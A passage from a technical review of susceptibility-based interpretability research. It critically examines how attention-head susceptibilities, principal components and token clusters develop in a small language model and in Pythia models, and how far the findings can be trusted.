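Wang and colleagues mapped the susceptibilities at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, which are close to the ends of LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5. PC1's share of the variance falls from 98.81 per cent at step 900 to 95.19 per cent at the end, so the share left for all the other principal components quadruples, from 1.19 to 4.81 per cent. The formula for equally correlated columns implies that the typical correlation between two heads falls from about 0.99 to 0.95.

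The heads' susceptibilities are most similar at a stage of training when the heads probably contribute least to the network's predictions. By step 900, the network has learned little beyond common pairs of tokens, and it can predict the second token of a pair directly from the first, without using its heads.

The term that all heads share in the published estimator could explain this. Suppose that disturbing a head at step 900 has a tenth of its later effect, both on the average loss and on the loss of each token. The head's own covariance is a product of these two effects, so it would be a hundredth of its later size. The shared term is the head's mean excess loss multiplied by a token value that comes mainly from disturbing the whole network, so it may still be a tenth of its later size. The shared term would then dominate every column early in training and become less important as the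 heads' effects grew. This argument is not in the papers, but the test proposed for the finished network would also work on draws from step 900.

The early estimates are also less reliable than the later ones. At step 900, the weights are far from the local minimum that the theory assumes. A chain that starts there may drift towards weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, making the head's mean excess loss too small or negative. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates of the learning coefficient throughout training by keeping the chains close to their starting point, but they warn that sampler settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. Wang and colleagues used the sampler settings that Baker and colleagues had used for the finished network.

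#### When the token patterns separate

At step 900, the colours that mark the token patterns are mixed together across the map. By step 9,000, word starts and word endings have moved towards opposite ends of the body, but most of the body still looks mixed. By step 17,500, the bands of the finished map are visible.

Wang and colleagues support these descriptions with a simpler measurement. Using about 2 million tokens, they tracked each head's average susceptibility for every token pattern over the course of training. These curves are the most reliable evidence about development because they use the original susceptibilities, without PCA or UMAP.

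The average for whitespace tokens starts to fall in both layers around step 1,000. The averages for word starts and word endings move apart rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000. The averages for induction patterns are small and negative until about step 2,000, then rise slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when they start to rise fast. Word starts therefore separate from word endings well before induction patterns do. This order fits the stages of training, since the network learns common sequences before it learns to copy.

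Each head's values average to zero over the training data, so the curves are not independent. If whitespace tokens become more negative, other tokens have to become more positive. The slow rise for induction patterns after step 2,000 could be partly due to the fall for whitespace.

The slow rise could also come from word endings, because a token can be both a word ending and the end of an induction pattern. For example, "ley" may count as both when it completes a repeated "Dursley". Word endings become more positive during LM2 and LM3, so any that also count as induction patterns would raise the induction average, even if the network had not yet learned to copy. A separate curve for induction patterns that are not word endings would show how much of the early rise comes from repetition.

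### Whether PC2 grows with the induction circuit

Three established measures are used to determine when the induction circuit forms. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends back to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token in a sequence of random tokens. The in-context-learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, so it becomes more negative as the network makes better use of a long context. K-composition, which is computed from the weights alone, measures how strongly the part of a second-layer head that determines where it attends reads from the output of a given first-layer head.

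| Measure | When it changes |
|---|---|
| K-composition of previous-token and induction heads | Gradually from about step 2,000, faster from about 8,500 |
| Prefix-matching score of the induction heads | Mostly during LM4 (8,500 to 17,000) |
| In-context-learning score | Mostly during LM4 |
| Average susceptibilities of induction patterns | Slowly from about step 2,000, fast from shortly before 10,000 |
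| PC2's share of the variance among induction tokens | From 2.3 per cent at step 9,000 to 6.4 per cent at 17,500 |

The fast rise in susceptibilities agrees well with all three established measures. The slow rise resembles only K-composition, which suggests that susceptibilities may detect the circuit while its heads are still becoming connected. The overlap with word endings and the fall for whitespace could also explain the slow rise.

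The dates are also approximate. The four mapped checkpoints are all on a list of 29 that Baker and colleagues used for another analysis. If the curves use the same list, the measurements come every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000, then every 2,500 steps for the rest of LM4. That spacing is close enough to place the fast rise near the start of LM4, but not to tell whether it comes before or after the rise in prefix matching.

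The multigram heads also change during LM4. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers starts to increase again, after falling in LM2, while K-composition between multigram heads and induction heads begins to decrease. PC2 contrasts the induction circuit with the multigram heads, so the timing alone can't show whether it grows because the circuit is forming, because the multigram heads are specialising, or both.

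#### The direction of the rise

The average susceptibilities of induction patterns rise in both layers, and by the sign rule a rise means a move towards suppression. If the induction heads came to express induction patterns in the absolute sense, their own averages should fall as the heads form, but Wang and colleagues do not describe these heads as an exception to the rise. This therefore fits the weaker reading of PC2, in which the induction heads suppress induction patterns less than the other heads do.

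#### What the rise from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent measures

The two percentages are the shares of the induction tokens' total variance that lie along PC2. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to a sharp increase in these tokens' variance along PC2, but the share can also rise if their variance along other directions falls.

PC2's share of the induction tokens' variance can rise even if their variance along PC2 stays the same. Suppose, for example, that the tokens have a variance of 10 along PC1, 0.25 along PC2 and none in other directions, so that PC2 accounts for 2.4 per cent of the total. If the tokens then move closer together along PC1 and their variance there falls to 4, PC2's share rises to 5.9 per cent.

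This is probably not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also plotted the PC2 scores of induction tokens and all other tokens at the four checkpoints. The induction tokens move away from the rest between steps 9,000 and 17,500 and stay apart until the end of training. These plots are better evidence than the percentages because the claim is about how far induction tokens lie from other tokens.

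### How the whitespace tokens leave the body and rejoin it

Early in training, whitespace tokens are spread evenly along the length of the body. At step 9,000, a cluster of them is completely separate from the body. By step 17,500, the cluster has rejoined the body at its tail end. Some time before the end of training, the cluster also attaches on its other side, among the newlines, and becomes the spacing fin.

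The cluster is already distinct while most of the body still looks scrambled, so the cluster cannot depend on a finished induction circuit. Attention to the previous token is a plausible cause, because it can distinguish spaces that follow other whitespace from those that don't. Hoogland and colleagues report that this attention rises slightly in some first-layer heads during LM2, and rises more in the two previous-token heads over LM3 and LM4.

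The complete separation may be less significant than it looks. UMAP links only near neighbours, so a few intermediate tokens, such as spaces that follow only one or two other spaces, can determine whether a cluster touches the body. If these tokens have enough neighbours on both sides, they connect the two. A small change in their susceptibilities could therefore detach or rejoin a cluster of thousands of tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the gap remained when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125, so it is less likely to be an artifact of that setting.

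The other training runs also suggest that the fin can form without the separation. Seed 2 shows a similar separation and seeds 3 and 4 do not, but all four networks end up with a fin. Wang and colleagues did not investigate why the seeds differ. They used the same four checkpoints for every seed, even though the stage boundaries differ slightly, so a cluster in seed 3 or 4 could have separated and rejoined between two checkpoints. There is no map between steps 900 and 9,000, a gap that covers most of LM2 and all of LM3.

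The attachment among the newlines happens after step 17,500, during LM5. Nobody has identified the main change in that stage, so the attachment might be a sign of what the network learns then. Wang and colleagues also computed the average susceptibilities of whitespace tokens by the length of the preceding run at all four checkpoints. Comparing those averages between steps 17,500 and 49,900 would show whether the network's responses changed or only the layout of the map.

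### Why checkpoints are hard to compare

Each UMAP map describes one checkpoint and has its own axes, so a token's position at step 9,000 can't be compared directly with its position at step 17,500. Wang and colleagues orient each map by drawing an arrow from its tail to its head. This lets readers compare where a token pattern lies along the body, but distances and shapes still have no common scale. The evidence for their description of tokens as "migrating" is the curves of average susceptibility rather than the maps.

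PCA has a similar problem, because the direction of PC2 can change during training. For example, a contrast between the two layers might hold 3 per cent of the variance at two checkpoints, while a contrast between induction patterns and word endings grows from 1 to 5 per cent. If the two contrasts are perpendicular to each other and to PC1, PC2 is the layer contrast at the first checkpoint and the induction contrast at the second. PC2's share rises only from 3 to 5 per cent, although the induction contrast's share has grown fivefold. With other numbers, PC2's share could stay the same even though PC2 had come to represent a different contrast.

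The example is relevant because the joint PC2 at the end of training is largely a contrast between layers. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the 2.3 and 6.4 per cent with the same loadings or with a new PC2 at each checkpoint. One could check whether the directions match by multiplying the two sets of loadings head by head and adding the products. The total is 1 or −1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

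Standardising each checkpoint separately would complicate the comparison further, because it would hide any overall growth in a head's responses.

### One PCA for all of training

Baker and colleagues avoided some of these problems in their dataset-level analysis. They ran a single PCA on the pooled values from all 29 checkpoints, so the directions are the same throughout training.

| Principal component | Share of variance | Heads with strong loadings |
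|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 85.78% | All heads, with the same sign |
| PC2 | 10.76% | Positive on 0:1, negative on 1:0 to 1:5 |
| PC3 | 1.63% | Positive on 0:0 and 0:5, negative on 0:2, 0:7, 1:6 and 1:7 |

PC2 separates the multigram heads of the second layer from the induction heads, as it does in the per-token analysis. It also resembles PC2 of the joint per-token matrix, which contrasts the two layers and has high loadings on the previous-token heads. But the induction circuit is split across components. The previous-token head 0:1 loads strongly on PC2, while the induction heads load strongly on PC3, with the opposite sign to the current-token head 0:5. The other previous-token head, 0:4, doesn't load strongly on either.

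#### How independent the check is

Baker and colleagues call this analysis an independent check but say broad agreement is unsurprising, because a head's susceptibility to a dataset is the average of its per-token values. They found a correlation of 0.958 between these averages and the directly measured values. The two analyses use separate draws of the weights, so the agreement is unlikely to come from sampling noise. But both analyses measure the same quantity in the same network with the same kind of estimator, which includes a term shared by all heads.

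The averages also mix many kinds of token, so PC2 may have a different cause in this analysis. Head 0:1 responds unusually to code, largely because of the space token. Its mean susceptibility for spaces in code is −1.89, compared with −1.49 for head 0:0. Because code contains so many spaces, this difference accounts for about a third of the gap between the two heads' total negative susceptibility on code. The prominence of head 0:1 in PC2 could therefore reflect the number of spaces in each dataset and have little to do with repeated pairs. Repeating the PCA without the code datasets would test this.

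The analysis gives a lot of weight to a period before the induction circuit exists, because ten of its 29 checkpoints fall in the first 900 steps, less than 2 per cent of training. Only four fall in LM4.

#### Patterns that PCA finds in random walks

A PCA of measurements over time can produce neat results even when the measurements follow no pattern. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved this in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018). They considered a point that takes random steps in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. As the number of steps grows, the share of the variance that the k-th principal component holds approaches

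6 / (π²k²),

which is about 61 per cent for PC1, 15 per cent for PC2 and 7 per cent for PC3. The scores also follow regular waves. Over the whole walk, PC1 traces half a cosine wave, PC2 a full wave and PC3 one and a half. Plotting one against another gives smooth loops known as Lissajous curves.

In a random walk, positions close together in time are similar because each is the previous one plus a small step. Slow changes therefore account for most of the variance, and PCA orders them from slowest to fastest. A bend in the resulting curve could easily look like the start of a new stage, even though the steps were random throughout.

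A steady drift in one direction increases PC1's share of the variance further. In a long random walk with drift, PC1 follows the drift, and the other components divide the remaining variance as the components of a walk without drift would, so PC2 would hold about 61 per cent of it. In the analysis of all the checkpoints, PC2 holds 76 per cent of the variance that remains after PC1.

That difference is weak evidence of real structure, because the theorem assumes many more dimensions than steps, and here there are 16 heads and 29 checkpoints for each dataset. A better test would be to simulate random walks with the same number of heads, the same correlations between them and the same gaps between checkpoints, and count how often PC2 reached 10.76 per cent.

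Hoogland and colleagues made a similar comparison for the vectors that represent positions in the text. PCA gave curves like those of a random walk, but PC1 accounted for 94.2 per cent of the variance at step 6,400, well above the 61 per cent expected for a random walk. They concluded that the vectors lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one. The theorem's assumption also fails here, since there are 1,024 positions and only 256 dimensions.

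The artefact is a smaller problem for the loadings that Baker and colleagues report. If the heads drifted independently and at random, we would not expect the six multigram heads of the second layer to load together. Correlated drift could make them load together, but that correlation would itself be a finding about those heads. The artefact does not affect the per-token matrices, because each describes a single checkpoint. The artefact would matter most to anyone who used the shape of the trajectories to date the stages.

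### Tracking tokens in a fixed basis

The clearest way to follow PC2 through training would be to fix its loadings, along with the mean and standard deviation of each head, and apply them at every checkpoint. If v_j is the loading of head j, μ_j its mean and s_j its standard deviation, the score of a token in context at step t is

z_t(xy) = Σ v_j (χ_xy,t(j) − μ_j) / s_j,

where χ_xy,t(j) is the susceptibility of head j at that step and the sum runs over all sixteen heads. Following the same tokens at every step would make the scores directly comparable.

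The choice of basis would still matter. Loadings from the end of training would show when the final structure appears, but could miss a temporary structure that had vanished by then. Loadings from all the checkpoints pooled together would be more likely to include it. One could also skip PCA and, for each layer, subtract the average susceptibility of the other heads from that of the circuit's heads, using the labels from 2024.

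Nobody appears to have published an analysis that projects per-token susceptibilities from throughout training onto fixed loadings. The pooled PCA by Baker and colleagues has a fixed basis, but each row represents a whole dataset, and their per-token results all come from step 49,900. Wang and colleagues have per-token values from throughout training but do not describe projecting them this way.

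The contrast between the circuit's heads and the other heads would be especially informative for induction patterns that are not word endings. If this contrast stayed near zero until about step 8,500 and then grew quickly, that would greatly strengthen the case for linking PC2 to the induction heads. If it instead grew steadily from step 900, PC2 would have begun as something other than a reflection of those heads.

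## Clusters in larger models

The analyses of the small network looked for a few directions that explain most of the variance. Baker and colleagues regard the results as evidence that simple analysis finds simple patterns in simple models. They do not expect PCA alone to suffice for larger models, and they leave open whether more elaborate methods will reveal more complex structure there.

PCA can miss rare patterns because it ranks directions by variance, so Gordon and colleagues looked for groups of similar tokens instead. They measured 32 components of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 datasets. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, a typical token in a standardised matrix with 32 columns lies about 5.7 units from the mean, while a group of 200 of these tokens would have to lie about 35 units away to account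 for 1 per cent of the variance.

### How the clusters are found

Gordon and colleagues standardise each column, as in the earlier studies, and then subtract each row's mean. An invented example with three tokens and four components shows the effect of this second step.

| Token | Standardised values | Row mean | Values after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5 | 2.1 | −0.1, −0.3, 0.0, +0.4 |
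| B | −1.0, −1.2, −0.9, −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.1, −0.3, 0.0, +0.4 |
| C | 2.2, 2.4, 2.1, 1.7 | 2.1 | +0.1, +0.3, 0.0, −0.4 |

Centring the rows removes the uniform mode, which would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. Before centring, token A is close to C and far from B. Afterwards, A and B are identical, because they differed only in their average level. Centring is exactly equivalent to removing PC1 only if all the loadings on PC1 are equal, although Gordon and colleagues call the two equivalent.

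Centring should also remove much of the term that all components share in the published estimator. That term adds the same list of token values to every column, scaled differently for each. Subtracting the row mean leaves only the part due to differences in scale, so the shared term is less likely to distort the clusters than to distort PC1.

The next step is a graph that links each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. A link between two tokens at distance d has the weight

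exp( −d² / (σ₁σ₂) ),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the distances from each token to its own 45th neighbour. As in UMAP, this adjusts for differences in density.

A cluster should have strong links inside it and weak links to everything else. Conductance measures this. For a group S that makes up less than half of the graph,

conductance of S = (weight of links leaving S) / (total weight of all links of the tokens in S).

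The denominator counts a link inside the group twice, once for each of its ends. Suppose four tokens are all linked to one another with weight 1, and two links with weight 0.5 lead outside the group. The six internal links contribute 12 to the denominator and the outside links contribute 1, so the conductance is 1/13, or about 0.08. If each of the four tokens instead had five outside links with weight 1, the conductance would be 20/32, or about 0.63. A group with no internal links has a conductance of 1.

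There are too many possible groups to check them all, so Gordon and colleagues search outwards from one randomly chosen token at a time. They consider a random walk along the links that jumps back to the starting token with probability 0.001 at each step. Personalised PageRank scores each token by how often this walk visits it. They approximate these scores for about 10,000 tokens and use them to put the tokens in order. They then compare the groups made up of the first token, the first two, the first three and so on, and choose the one with the lowest conductance.

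It then applies three rules:

- If the group contains more than 99 per cent of the tokens that the search reached, the start was probably in the dense main body of the data. The program rejects the group and stops using any of those tokens as starting points.
- If the group has fewer than 20 tokens, the program treats the starting token as isolated.
- Otherwise, it accepts the group as a cluster.

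The search ends when less than 0.1 per cent of the tokens remain as possible starting points.

These rules set no maximum conductance, so a group can count as a cluster without being well separated, although Gordon and colleagues mention a conductance threshold among their limitations. The rules also limit a cluster to the roughly 10,000 tokens that a search reaches. This may explain why full stops at the end of ordinary sentences form a visible group in the UMAP map but have no cluster in the list of examples.

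### What the 510 clusters contain

The search found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each. If they do not overlap, they contain about 64 per cent of the sample. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them by hand. They call the clusters interpretable, though one is labelled "Not clear" and another has no description.

Some clusters group different tokens that play a similar role. One contains "However", "Thus", "Therefore" and similar sentence openers. Others contain variable names after a multiplication sign, or the exponents 4 to 7. In other cases, the same token appears in different clusters depending on how it is used.

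| Token | Use | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Decimal point | C127 |
| Full stop | End of a sentence after a variable name | C198 |
| Full stop | After "U.S" in legal citations | C308, C474 |
| ( | Before the argument of a function | C81, C95, C349 |
| ( | Before a multiple-choice option | C241, C316 |
| * | Multiplication | C15, C57 |
| * | Marks italic text | C504 |
| 00 | Minutes in a time | C389 |
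| 00 | Part of a hexadecimal number | C65 |

Baker and colleagues had found a few tokens with two typical values in the small network. The list for Pythia-14M is much longer and comes from an automatic search rather than from inspecting single heads.

#### How well the labels fit

To check the labels, Gordon and colleagues scored 30 random tokens from each of twelve clusters. In seven of the clusters, including every cluster they had chosen at random, more than 90 per cent of the tokens fitted the theme. The worst result was for C455, labelled as capital letters in words and names, where 15 tokens fitted, 12 did not, and 3 were doubtful. This poor score matters more because C455 is large, with 5,122 tokens.

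The scoring was also somewhat generous. It excluded doubtful tokens from the total, so C294 (months and seasons) scored 92 per cent with 24 clear matches out of 30. The published list labels C217 as the content of HTML closing tags, but the theme used for scoring also included citations. At least four of the cluster's 30 tokens are the letter "b" in the reference codes of journal articles. The "b" in a closing tag is the same token, so part of this cluster may reflect the token rather than its role in HTML.

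There are also fewer than 510 different patterns. Clusters C186 and C493 both contain "been" after "have", "has" or "had", and C306 and C348 both contain the same separator between Hacker News comments. The network may respond differently to the two clusters in each pair in ways the labels don't describe, or the search may have split one group in two.

More than 100 cluster labels mention the dataset of maths problems, which supplied only a thirteenth of the tokens. A program generated these problems from a small number of templates, so many of their contexts are almost identical. Tokens in near-identical contexts will have similar susceptibilities in any model that uses the context. The many maths clusters may therefore reflect the dataset more than the internal structure of Pythia-14M.

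#### Linked clusters

Some clusters correspond to successive parts of a larger structure. HTML has clusters for the opening bracket `<`, for tag names such as "div", for attributes such as "class", for the `="` that follows an attribute, and for the start, content and end of the closing tag. Code has clusters for `if (`, for the brace that opens a block, and for indentations of four and eight spaces. Gordon and colleagues describe similar sequences for maths problems, multiple-choice questions and LaTeX.

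Two clusters can be considered linked when tokens from the first often appear in the contexts of the second. One hypothesis is that such links in the data give rise to interacting structure in the model. But the links are defined by the text, so they would exist whether or not any parts of the network interact. Changing an opening tag and measuring the susceptibilities of the matching closing tag would be more informative.

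The Pythia vocabulary has a separate token for each run of up to 24 spaces, so indentations of four and eight spaces are different tokens. The indentation clusters are therefore not evidence that the network counts spaces. The spacing fin in the small network depended on long runs of separate whitespace tokens, and the Pythia tokenizer would encode most of those runs as one or two tokens.

The study also does not extend the best-supported finding from the small network. Its taxonomy has categories for grammar, maths, code, formatting and fixed phrases, but none for induction patterns. Some clusters may contain many repeated pairs even if their labels don't indicate this, since the earlier occurrence of a pair can be hundreds of tokens away.

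### Many places and few axes

A susceptibility matrix can have a low dimension and still contain hundreds of clusters, because a cluster is a location in the space of susceptibilities, while the components are the axes of that space. Nine axes with two distinguishable positions on each would allow 512 combinations, enough for every cluster in Pythia-14M.

A few directions can also dominate the variance while the clusters differ mainly along others. PC1 explains 71 per cent of the variance in Pythia-14M. If its loadings are close to equal, centring the rows removes nearly all of that variance, and the search for clusters uses only the remaining 29 per cent or so. In the small network, likewise, numeric tokens and the spacing fin stood out only in minor directions.

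A network can therefore have learned many patterns even if its susceptibilities are low-dimensional. We also cannot infer from the number of clusters how many directions matter. To find out, we could repeat the search with only the first five or ten principal components of the centred matrix and count how many clusters survive.

The axes probably include components other than attention heads. For Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, Gordon and colleagues list 410 components, whereas Baker and colleagues count 384 heads. The 26 extra components could be one MLP for each of the 24 layers, plus the two sets of weights that turn tokens into vectors and back. If so, the clusters may partly depend on parts of the network that the small-model studies could not include or did not measure.

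### What a one-token cluster shows

Many clusters consist almost entirely of one token, such as "been" or the exponent 2. Gordon and colleagues interpret such clusters as a sign that internal structure has specialised for a pattern, but one-token clusters could have a simpler explanation.

The network predicts every "been" through the same output weights. If a change to some component makes "been" more likely in general, the loss falls for many occurrences of "been". Those occurrences will then have similar susceptibilities for that component, even if the network has no mechanism for the perfect tense. A cluster defined by a single token is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism beyond the one that outputs the token.

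A token that splits into several clusters by use is better evidence, because the output weights are the same in every cluster. Something about the context must separate the opening bracket of a function from that of a multiple-choice option. Gordon and colleagues conclude that such uses involve different computational mechanisms. However, the two uses also differ in their surrounding words and often in how predictable the token is, so a single mechanism that responds to these differences could also separate them.

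The clearest support for this view is a control experiment with plain Gaussian noise, which ignores the loss. The text was the same, so any grouping that came from the text alone should still have appeared.

| | Ordinary draws | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average size | 976 tokens | 567 tokens |
| Average entropy of the tokens in a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Opening and closing quotation marks | Separate | Mixed |

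The entropy measures how varied a cluster's tokens are. If Gordon and colleagues used natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.23 corresponds to about 3.4 equally common tokens and 0.94 to about 2.6. So only a few distinct tokens are common in a typical cluster, with either kind of draw.

The split between quotation marks disappeared, so it depends on how the weights are sampled and not only on the text. But 288 clusters remained, so many of them form even when the sampling does not favour low loss.

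Even when a cluster reflects a mechanism, it does not show which parts of the network are responsible. The published list gives each cluster a label, a category and sometimes a matching feature from another method, but it does not include attention heads. Researchers could look for candidates by averaging each component's susceptibility over a cluster, then test them by ablation.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

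A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few "features" chosen from a large set. A feature is often active for a recognisable kind of text. Sparse autoencoders and susceptibilities are very different methods, so both would be more credible if they found the same groups of tokens.

No suitable autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used features from three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer. They sampled up to 30 tokens from each cluster and ran Pythia-70M on a window of about 60 tokens around each one. A feature counted as unusually active if its value at the sampled token was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile of its values in that window. A feature matched the cluster if it was unusually active at 80 per cent or more of the sampled tokens.

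By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 per cent) had a matching feature. For example, one feature was unusually active for 93.3 per cent of the sampled tokens in C95, a cluster of opening brackets of functions. To check that matching features were specific, Gordon and colleagues measured how often each one was unusually active in 20 other random clusters. This baseline was 4.3 per cent for the feature that matched C95, and below 5 per cent for almost all the others.

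We can't tell whether 50.8 per cent is impressive, because the baseline does not measure how often uninteresting groups of tokens match a feature. If we grouped tokens by spelling alone, with every "been" in one group and every "States" in another, many of the groups would probably match a feature too, because autoencoders often have features for single tokens.

The published list also contains some odd matches. The same feature from layer 3 matches five clusters:

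- "Let" at the start of a maths problem
- the variable v after "Let"
- the word "usepackage" in LaTeX
- the "D" at the start of the function name DSP16
- a path separator in Enron email addresses

These patterns have little in common except that they come from highly repetitive text. A feature can therefore match a cluster without representing the pattern in its label. The baseline could be low even if this happens, because five clusters are only about 1 per cent of the total.

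Gordon and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the match rate, because several features are usually active for the same token, while their method assigns each token to at most one cluster. They claim that the two methods are consistent, but not that clusters and features correspond one to one.

### The same clusters in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters

Gordon and colleagues also computed susceptibilities for five larger Pythia models, using the same tokens. They took the clusters from Pythia-14M and measured their conductance in each larger model's graph. Conductance was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens.

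This is evidence that the clusters are not accidents of one model or one set of draws. But random groups are a weak baseline. In a random group of 200 tokens out of 780,000, any given neighbour has about a 0.03 per cent chance of also belonging to the group, so almost every link leads outside it. Groups that shared a token and a dataset would be a stricter comparison. The models also share a vocabulary and were all trained on the Pile, so they could agree because they learned the same regularities from the same text.

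Searching for new clusters in the larger models worked less well.

| Model | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

Nearly all the clusters in the larger models had a recognisable theme, but most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. A model a hundred times larger probably has not learned only half as many patterns, so the lower number of clusters probably reflects the limits of the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more parameters, that distances are noisier with more components, and that clusters may be less distinct in a model that responds to more patterns. They propose using dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, to separate overlapping patterns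 in the susceptibilities.

#### What it costs

Baker and colleagues estimate that the computation for one checkpoint grows in proportion to

m C (T + kF),

where m is the number of components, C the number of draws (about a hundred), T the time for one training step, k the number of datasets and F the time for one forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions without updating any weights.

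The researchers estimate that analyzing all 384 heads at a single checkpoint costs about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, or roughly $5 and $13 per head. Following Pythia-1.4B through 29 checkpoints, as they did for the small network, would therefore cost about $145,000. They say preliminary work suggests that a subset of the heads may be enough.

The formula allows for one training step per draw, but Gordon and colleagues took 160 steps between draws for the two largest models. Their run on Pythia-1.4B used 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours.

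Baker and colleagues see no theoretical or practical obstacle to scaling to models with 10 billion parameters. They note that a team including two of them, Hoogland and Murfet, has already used similar sampling to estimate learning coefficients in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. That result suggests that the sampling is feasible, but a learning coefficient is one number for a whole model, while a susceptibility matrix requires a reliable estimate for every token and component.

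## Tests of whether a direction is a mechanism

Calling PC2 "the induction circuit" implies three claims: that the direction is stable, so a fresh measurement would find it again; that it corresponds to heads whose function other methods have established; and that changing the tokens that score highly on it changes the circuit. A direction could satisfy one of these claims and fail the others. For example, a stable direction may have nothing to do with any mechanism.

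### Stability under new tokens

Baker and colleagues drew ten new samples of 20,000 tokens per dataset, and the head loadings and the token percentages at each end barely changed. Wang and colleagues ran the same check on the token percentages for the matrix that joins both layers.

The redraws are a weak test because they change very little. They come from a pool of about 163,700 tokens per dataset, so any two draws share about 12 per cent of their tokens. All ten also seem to use the same 160 stretches of text. If two unusual files supply most of the long runs of spaces in a dataset, every redraw will include many tokens from both. Drawing whole stretches at random, instead of single tokens, would show how much the directions depend on particular documents.

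### Errors from sampling the weights

All ten redraws also use the same random settings of the weights, so they cannot reveal errors from using too few settings, and such errors could look meaningful. This argument is inferred from the formula and does not appear in the papers.

For a given head, every token's estimate uses the same list of excess losses, one per draw. Suppose the head has no real connection to closing brackets or word starts, and that tokens of the same kind become easier or harder to predict together. With four draws, the deviations from the mean might be as follows.

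| Draw | Excess loss of the head | Loss on closing brackets | Loss on word starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |

The covariance is +0.01 for closing brackets and −0.01 for word starts, so every closing bracket gets a susceptibility of −0.01 and every word start gets +0.01. A researcher would interpret this as a head that expresses brackets and suppresses word starts. But both values arose by chance from four draws, so finding recognisable kinds of token at the two ends of a direction does not prove that the direction is real.

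Chance correlations are smaller with 400 draws, but the draws are not independent. At every step, the tether in SGLD pulls each weight back by a fraction εγ/2, or 15 per cent, of its displacement. If each step supplies one draw, successive positions have a correlation of about 0.85 in directions where the loss is flat. The 400 draws are then equivalent, by the usual formula for correlated samples, to about 32 independent draws for a quantity that is linear in the weights and about 64 for a quadratic one. Two unrelated quantities would typically show a chance correlation of 0.12 to 0.18. Where the loss is steep, successive draws are less correlated and the error is smaller.

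The published shares of variance give a rough limit on how much of each direction could be noise. If every head had an independent error of the same size, the errors would add equally to all directions, so they could account for no more variance in any direction than the smallest principal component holds. In layer 1, the last five components together hold 0.36 per cent of the variance, an average of 0.07 per cent each. PC2 holds 0.39 per cent, more than five times that average, and PC3 holds 0.11 per cent, about one and a half times. Layer 0 gives similar ratios. This kind of noise could therefore account for much of PC3 but little of PC2. The limit would be too low if token losses moved along only a few patterns, because the errors would then be concentrated in a few directions. But noise cannot explain why PC2 separates the right heads in all four networks, since each network had its own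 chains.

Wang and Murfet provide a partial check on the sampler. They used a step size of 0.0003 instead of 0.001 and 300 draws per chain instead of 100, and reported new shares of variance for the original network.

| Estimate | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 | PC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 95.19% | 2.62% | 0.58% | 0.33% | 0.28% |
| Wang and Murfet | 95.75% | 2.24% | 0.50% | 0.33% | 0.24% |

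The agreement is reassuring, but two runs could produce similar shares from different directions. The new chains also cover about the same stretch of the process as the old ones, because they take three times as many draws at about a third of the step size. A more direct test would compute one matrix from two of the four chains and another from the remaining two, then correlate the same tokens' PC2 scores across the two matrices. Nobody has published this comparison, and it would need no new sampling if the draws still exist.

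### Why neighbouring components can rotate

A small error does more harm to some principal components than to others. Take two components with variances λ₁ and λ₂, and suppose that an error adds a covariance c between their scores. PCA then returns axes rotated by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (λ₁ − λ₂).

The rotation grows as the gap between the variances shrinks. The table gives the formula's results for the published shares, with c set to 0.02 percentage points of the total variance.

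| Neighbouring components | Gap between their shares | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| PC2 and PC3, both layers together | 2.04 | 0.6° |
| PC2 and PC3, layer 0 | 1.10 | 1° |
| PC2 and PC3, layer 1 | 0.28 | 4° |
| PC4 and PC5, both layers together | 0.05 | 19° |
| PC3 and PC4, layer 1 | At most 0.04 | At least 22° |

The last row uses the fact that PC4 in layer 1 must hold at least the average of the last five components.

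An error that would barely move PC2 could substantially change which heads load on PC3 in layer 1, the direction that Baker and colleagues call bracket matching. The ten redraws show that the choice of tokens does not cause such an error, but they do not show whether the sampler does.

When two components rotate into each other, the plane they span hardly changes. Numeric tokens, which stand out on PC5 in the joint matrix, might stand out on a mixture of PC4 and PC5 in another run, even if the network treats them the same way in both. Comparing planes between runs would avoid mistaking a rotation for a real difference.

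### Comparison with ablation and direct effects

If a direction describes what heads do, it should agree with other measures of what they do. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation, in which they set a head's output to zero and recorded how much the loss on each token rose. They show results for heads 0:0 and 1:2 on code and on maths problems, and the correlation is negligible in all four cases.

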